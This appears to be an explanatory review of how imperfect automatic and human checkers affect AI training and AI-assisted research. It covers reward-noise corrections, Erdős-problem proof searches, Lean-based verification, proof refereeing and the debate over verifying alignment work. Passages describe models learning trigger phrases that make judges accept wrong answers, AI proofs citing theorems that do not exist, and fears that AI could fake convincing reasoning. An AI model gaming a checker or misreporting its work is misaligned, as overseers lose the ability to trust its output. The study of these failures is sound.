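The study also had a high base rate of correct programs. About half of the programs that the main model wrote during training passed both sets of tests, and at least four fifths of its rewarded programs passed the extended tests. The small effect on accuracy is therefore good evidence about easy tasks with slightly weak tests, but little evidence about tasks where one answer in a thousand is correct. On tasks where a wrong program always passed, few groups also contained a correct program, which is closer to the situation on hard tasks.

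Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. These counts predicted which tasks would produce wrong rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the main model. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the wrong rewards. A developer can therefore find much of the problem with little computation, provided that stricter tests exist and the untrained model passes the original tests often enough to reveal it.

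### Errors shared by a whole group

GRPO's averaging reduces the effect of checker mistakes that vary within a group, but the eight answers in a group all respond to the same task and often have the same form. A checker that can't read fractions may reject all eight correct answers to a problem whose solution is a fraction.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this on 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to mathematics problems. The checkers were simple programs that compared each answer with the official one. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a group. By the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, eight answers then carry as much information about checker errors as 1.7 independent answers (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)). The correlation was close to zero for answers that differed only in how they wrote a unit, 0.47 for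 fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

Xin cautions that shared difficulty could produce part of this correlation. If a checker makes many errors on some problems and few on others, pooling the problems creates a correlation even when the errors on each problem are independent. Xin also calculated the correlation from the programs' verdicts and the official answers, without human labels, so it's not certain what counts as a checker error. Xin did not train a model on these rewards, so the study doesn't show that the correlation changes what a model learns.

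When a checker gives every answer in a group the same wrong verdict, the advantages are zero and a correct solution goes unrewarded. This suggests that a larger group is no substitute for a better checker, since more answers of the same form would get the same verdict. A vote among checkers that all misread the form wouldn't help either.

### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows t and f, a simple formula can make the average reward right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it the backward correction:

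corrected reward = (r − f)/(t − f)

where r is 1 if the checker accepts and 0 if it rejects. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, an accepted answer gets 1.12 and a rejected one −0.06. A correct answer then earns 0.9 × 1.12 − 0.1 × 0.06, or 1 on average, and a wrong answer earns 0, exactly as with a perfect checker.

The correction makes the average reward right but can't identify which answers are wrong. At a base rate of one in 1,000, 98% of the answers that get a reward of 1.12 are still wrong, and the developer needs many groups for the effects of those errors to cancel. The corrected rewards also become extreme when t and f are close. A judge with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5 would produce rewards of 5 and −5, which makes training unstable. When the researchers tested the correction with deliberately misjudged error rates, overestimates reduced accuracy the most.

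Their forward correction needs only t. It weights the update from an accepted answer by 1 − t and from a rejected answer by −t, which is 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. The average weight is t(1 − t) − (1 − t)t = 0 for a correct answer and f − t for a wrong one. On average, training therefore pushes down wrong answers and leaves correct ones alone, so the share of correct answers rises. Because the formula doesn't divide by t − f, it avoids the extreme rewards of the backward correction.

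Neither correction works if a developer applies it to the rewards before GRPO compares the answers in a group. Each correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO undoes this when it subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after that step, which requires changing the training method as well as the checker.

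To estimate t during training, the researchers had a small language model re-examine a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They treated all accepted answers as correct, which is reasonable for a strict rule-based checker but prevented them from estimating f. Across six sets of mathematics problems, using this estimate with the forward correction raised four models' average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over uncorrected rule-based rewards. The gain comes from rewarding correct answers that the rules had missed, so it doesn't show that the method can deal with wrong acceptances.

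Using the language model's own verdicts instead of the rules gave worse results for all four models. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after. A more flexible checker can recognize correct answers that rules miss and still be a poor source of rewards.

Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on an answer's format. They made the checker accept 20% of wrong answers, and reject 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Without correction, training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The equation from Rad and colleagues would have predicted slower improvement, since t was well above f for every format. The backward correction raised accuracy to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%, so both can tolerate some violation of their assumptions. But in a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Zhu and Kang used a model's own mistakes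 as official answers, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

No one has tested those corrections on wrong answers that a model learns to produce because the checker accepts them, which makes f rise during training. Improving the checker has worked better in this case, but only partly. Researchers retrained one judge on phrases that had led it to accept wrong answers, and this prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found phrases that made the retrained judge accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers. In the arithmetic experiments, using a fully reliable checker on every tenth training step meant that progress was delayed instead of stalling. Preventing collapse required using that checker on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

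Since f depends on what the generator currently writes, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking a more trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward, because the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls.

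## When people are the last check

Gupta and Joshi recommend tracking the more trusted measure, which is often a person's judgement. In research, where nobody has an answer key, people are usually also the last to examine an answer before others rely on it. Experts have little time, so developers use an automatic checker to filter the answers first. The checker's precision determines how many wrong answers the experts read for every right one.

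### Google's search through the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many questions the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In December 2025, a team based mainly at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent that uses Google's Gemini model, on the 700 problems the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) follows Aletheia's answers through several stages of checking.

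Aletheia's AI checker, which reads proofs written in ordinary prose, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly reduced these to 27, which domain experts then examined carefully. The researchers set aside 12 of the 212 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

| Answers that the AI checker passed | Number | Share of the 200 |
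|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Technically correct, but beside the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and on the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Correct, on the intended question and seemingly new | 5 | 2.5% |

The checker's precision was therefore 31.5%, 6.5% or 2.5%, depending on what counts as correct. Mathematicians graded about 15 answers for each one that addressed the intended question, and 40 for each one that seemed new. If all 13 answers that addressed the intended question were among the 27 that survived the quick human filter, the filter raised precision from 6.5% to 48%. It must also have removed at least 36 of the technically correct answers, because only 14 of the 27 survivors were not among those 13.

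Nobody graded the 488 answers that the AI checker rejected, so its true acceptance rate is unknown. Counting one answer per problem and leaving out the ambiguous ones, at most 625 answers were flawed, and the checker passed 137 of them. Its false acceptance rate f was therefore at least 22%, and a pass raised the odds that an answer was technically correct by a factor of at most 4.6. These figures describe the agent's final answers, and the rate for individual drafts could be different if the agent wrote several per problem.

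The experts found it harder to judge the value of the correct answers than to find the wrong ones. They spent the most time checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed what Erdős had meant. These checks reduced the number of seemingly new solutions from nine to five. Of the other eight good answers, five pointed to published solutions and three were rediscoveries. One of the rediscovered problems had been settled by a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without its authors noticing. Another was a variant of a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. The researchers read the agent's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied these three solutions, but it may have absorbed them in training. The experts thought none of the five new results would merit a research paper by itself.

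Most of the 50 misdirected answers arose because Aletheia chose a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term. Bloom's site explains which definitions its problems use, but nobody had given Aletheia that page. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts explained that Erdős's wording was faulty.

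A second AI checker or a stronger generator would probably have misread the same problem text in the same way. Giving the agent the page of definitions might have prevented many of these misreadings with almost no extra work. The researchers plan to propose corrected statements for the faulty problems.

### A perfect proof checker and a wrong statement

A perfect formal proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs. But if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings, it would have accepted the 50 misdirected ones. Of the 63 proofs that passed, only 13, or 21%, would have addressed the intended question.

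Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a benchmark around such a checker. Bloom chose 65 problems from the 652 still open on his site, looking for those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. They became 68 conjectures in the language of the proof checker Lean. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture, and a program called Comparator examines the result in an isolated environment:

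1. It compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the conjecture, including every definition that the conjecture depends on. A submission can't pass by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true.
2. It rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms, so a submission can't simply assume the result.
3. It runs the whole proof again through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each logical step.

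Only the text of the proof leaves the model's environment, so tampering with the model's own copy of Lean does not affect the check. A wrong proof could pass only if there were a fault in the kernel, in Comparator or in the isolation around them. For the formal statement, f is therefore close to zero.

With such a low f, a low base rate costs money but does not leave experts with many wrong proofs to review. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more, two of them in only one attempt out of three. It also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures without resolving any, and Comparator passed none of these attempts. If each had ended in a wrong proof, a checker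 with an f of 22% would have passed about 38 of them to mathematicians.

Requiring proofs in Lean lowers the true acceptance rate. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, often because the argument relies on standard results that aren't yet in Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. Some research questions can't yet be stated in Lean.

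Other benchmarks of open problems require an object that an ordinary program can test, such as a graph or a formula, but their checks are weaker. HorizonMath, for example, accepts a formula that matches a known value to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not proof. The maintainers of another benchmark removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs that checked those problems couldn't detect correct solutions reliably enough.

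The remaining weakness of a proof checker such as Lean is that it can't detect a mistranslated statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, describes a model that scores how well a formal statement matches its source. This model is another imperfect checker, with its own t and f. Its scores may save reviewers time, but they can't establish that the two statements are equivalent.

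Even rare misstatements can account for most of a system's valid proofs, because mistakes often make a problem easier. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 formal statements are wrong in a way that makes them easy, and that a system resolves all of those and 1% of the rest. It would produce about 60 valid proofs, but only 16% of them would address the intended question. If it could resolve 20% of the correctly stated problems, the share would be 79%. The arithmetic is the same as for a checker with a small f, except that the error is in the problem statement, before the generator starts.

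An earlier project shows how much interpretation valid proofs can require. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. These covered seven problems, and the agent unambiguously settled only four of the seven. One of the other problems used the word "density", which has several meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under a second, while a third remains open. For another problem, the agent had resolved only a variant.

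For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 statements from a public library of formalized conjectures. Where a problem had several versions, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. A language-model pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom compared every one with the original problem. He is unusually well placed to do this, though the case of problem 75 suggests that even a faithful copy of the source may not be enough. Checking statements in advance has a practical advantage over grading proofs, because a reviewer checks each statement once and it can then be used for every later model and attempt.

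Experts still have to read the proofs to learn anything from them. Bloom has written informal explanations of Astra's five solutions, but he and Adamczewski regard these explanations as placeholders until someone works through the details. For problem 74, the formal theorem establishes only that a function with a certain property exists. Its proof appears to give an explicit function, which someone reading only the theorem would miss.

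### What it takes to grade 39 proofs

When nobody can state a problem formally, or when the system can only write prose, experts have to judge the whole proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports such an evaluation on ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their research but not yet published. Four AI systems, run in May and June 2026, produced 39 proofs, one fewer than planned because of a technical fault.

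Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June. The organizers assigned each proof to two or three referees and hid which system had written it. Referees could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to judge the proof themselves, which should have made their errors more independent than those of a panel that discusses its verdict. The editors then combined the reports into one decision.

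| System | Flawless or minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of running the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 proofs (44%) passed. Momus accounted for nearly half of the rejections, and its developers said technical faults had spoiled its run. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, also the main model in two of the other systems, wrote its ten proofs for an average of less than $12 each.

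The referees' time was the larger burden. If all thirty worked for both days, they spent about one and a half expert days per proof, or three and a half for each proof that passed. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). According to the magazine, reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this kind of grading has to start again with every new system.

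The way the systems wrote slowed the referees down. The systems often explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. One proof quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Another proof treated a property that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, an error that a non-specialist would find hard to isolate. In a third, the referees spent a long time on a supposedly known fact before concluding that it was probably true but unpublished, and that proving it would take substantial work.

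Referees also had to decide how large a gap could be before a proof failed. Under the organizers' rule, a gap was minor if the referee was so sure a knowledgeable mathematician could repair it that nobody would need to check the repair. Borderline cases remained, and Scientific American gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten.

Nobody measured how often the referees were wrong, since their verdicts served as the truth. They also had something unavailable in new research, a solution to each problem that one person had written and another had checked. Because they knew the right answer, they could quickly reject two proofs that reached the wrong one.

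Whether checking was easier than solving depended on the problem. The sixth problem's two authors worked on it for four or five months in total, far longer than anyone needed to referee the AI proofs. The seventh took its authors three or four hours. Refereeing took up to one and a half expert days per proof on average, which suggests that checking the seventh was no faster than solving it, although the organizers did not record the time for each problem.

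### Searching for a known software flaw

Security researchers face the same problem when a language model reports possible flaws in a program. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025), Heelan measured how often OpenAI's o3 model found a flaw he had already discovered in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it that reporting nothing was better than reporting a false flaw, and repeated the query 100 times.

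Heelan says that o3 found the flaw in 8 of the 100 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and produced 28 false reports. These counts add up to 102, and he doesn't explain why. Two runs may each have produced two reports, or one of the counts may be slightly wrong. As published, the figures give 8 correct reports out of 36, a precision of 22%. If one count is too high by two, precision was between 18% and 24%, so the discrepancy matters little.

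Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the same flaw in 1 run out of 100. Both rates are uncertain because o3 found the flaw so few times. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15% for the smaller body of code and reaches about 5% for the larger one. Among the other reports on the larger body, he noticed one that described a similar flaw he hadn't known about, and it proved to be real. He put the ratio of useful to useless output for the larger body at about 1 to 50.

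A person who reads reports in random order until one is correct would read between four and five on average at a precision of 22%, but about 50 at a precision of 2%. When most reports are wrong, the reader may also start to miss the correct ones, which would lower the human checker's t. Some of o3's reports on the first flaw explained why Heelan's proposed repair was inadequate. He saw this only later, and he doubted that he would have read every report closely enough to notice it among so many false ones.

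Reported software flaws are easier to check than prose proofs because researchers can often confirm a flaw by demonstrating it on a test system. Heelan wrote in reply to a reader that it would not matter if 99% of the reports were nonsense, as long as a mechanism could verify them and filter out the bad ones. His experiment had no such mechanism. Its percentages are weak evidence about current tools because it covered one flaw in one program, used models that are now more than a year old, and relied on his own classification of the reports.

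### The dispute over checking alignment research

Proofs and software flaws at least have agreed standards of correctness. Some researchers also want AI systems to do most of the research on AI alignment, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, said he would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks so that output could grow 10, 100 or 1,000 times.

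If people have to check every result, and checking takes 5% as long as doing the work, output can grow at most twentyfold. For output to grow a hundredfold, checking must take no more than 1% as long, or people must check only part of the work.

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike proposed building a system just good enough to help researchers develop better alignment methods, instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once. A critic in the discussion objected that if developers select research proposals that look good to a reviewer, they also select ones that fool the reviewer, so evaluation would be no easier than generation. Another participant answered that this depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognize good work far more easily than they produce it, and alignment research probably lies somewhere between those fields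 and ones where everything rests on complicated judgements.

One commenter illustrated the objection with numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible texts of a certain length look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, and 2^100 of them would work. A system that picked a promising text at random would almost never pick one that works. It would need another 100 bits of selection for proposals that work, where each bit doubles the chance of picking one.

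When a judge accepts 90% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.05), each acceptance multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by 18, which is about 4.2 bits of evidence. Supplying 100 bits would take 24 such judges, all accepting the proposal and all making independent mistakes. If the judges all accept the same 1% of wrong proposals, they can't supply more than about 6.6 bits together, however many there are.

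But nobody writes proposals by picking texts at random. Another commenter pointed out that the counting argument would apply equally to human authors, yet their work is not almost always persuasive nonsense. The critic replied that people can observe their own reasoning and so trust the process behind a proposal as well as the result, whereas faking a convincing line of thought might be easier for an AI system than following one. The disagreement is therefore largely about the base rate, or how often the generator's proposals are good before anyone reviews them. The figures of 2^200 and 2^100 can't settle this because they are invented.

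Leike conceded part of the objection. He thought it unlikely that people can avoid ever accepting a bad proposal, but he defended the weaker claim that they can evaluate proposals well enough with AI assistance. He also argued that precision matters much more than recall (the true acceptance rate), because a developer can make up for low recall with more compute.

As with any checker, this holds only if the reviewer accepts some proposals of the kind that would work. It is also less secure if developers train the generator on the reviewer's verdicts, because this training can raise f. One participant suggested avoiding this by training models to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding them for approval. Imitation would keep errors closer to those human researchers already make, but would not remove them.

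John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the principle that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Wentworth argues that the usual examples, such as solving equations and guessing passwords, come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy it is to check a solution. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

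Several replies accepted the example but questioned its relevance. A customer who wants a program that stops can insist on one that obviously does and send back anything unclear, in effect accepting a low t in return for a low f. The author can also supply a proof that the program stops, which is much easier to check than the program alone. Similarly, another commenter noted that multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that the result has exactly two prime factors is very hard unless the author supplies the factors.

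Defenders of Wentworth's argument answered that the dangerous case is a program that looks obviously fine but isn't. Reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers needn't catch every error, and writing secure software is easier than establishing that someone else's software is secure. The other side replied that developers can use a second AI system to look for flaws, and that people can verify a specific flaw once someone has pointed it out. As with one-sided verification of proofs, a confirmed flaw justifies rejecting a proposal, but a search that finds no flaws doesn't show that the proposal is sound.

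In cryptography, a check that looks easy can depend on a lot of earlier work. One commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. Alignment researchers have had much less time to learn how proposals fail, and the critic of Leike's plan argued that they still lack the precise concepts that make evaluation easy in mathematics.

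Both discussions are arguments, and neither measures how often reviewers accept a bad alignment proposal. In the mathematical studies, the mathematicians who graded Aletheia's answers, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, found 137 flawed ones that the AI checker had passed. First Proof's referees failed 22 of 39 proofs, including several that were openly incomplete. These results give some support to the view that people can recognize bad work that an AI system presents as good, at least in a field that both sides consider favourable. Neither study measured how many errors the graders missed, and nobody had trained the systems to win those graders' approval.

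Participants in Wentworth's discussion disagreed about what the absence of known counterexamples shows. One argued that if there were many flaws that reviewers can't recognize even after someone explains them, people would have found some. He cited a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, where laypeople can see the trick fairly quickly once someone points it out. His opponent replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws however common they were. Researchers could avoid that difficulty by planting flaws in sound proposals and counting how many of the altered proposals reviewers accept. That would measure f for the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant, but a capable AI system might produce other kinds.
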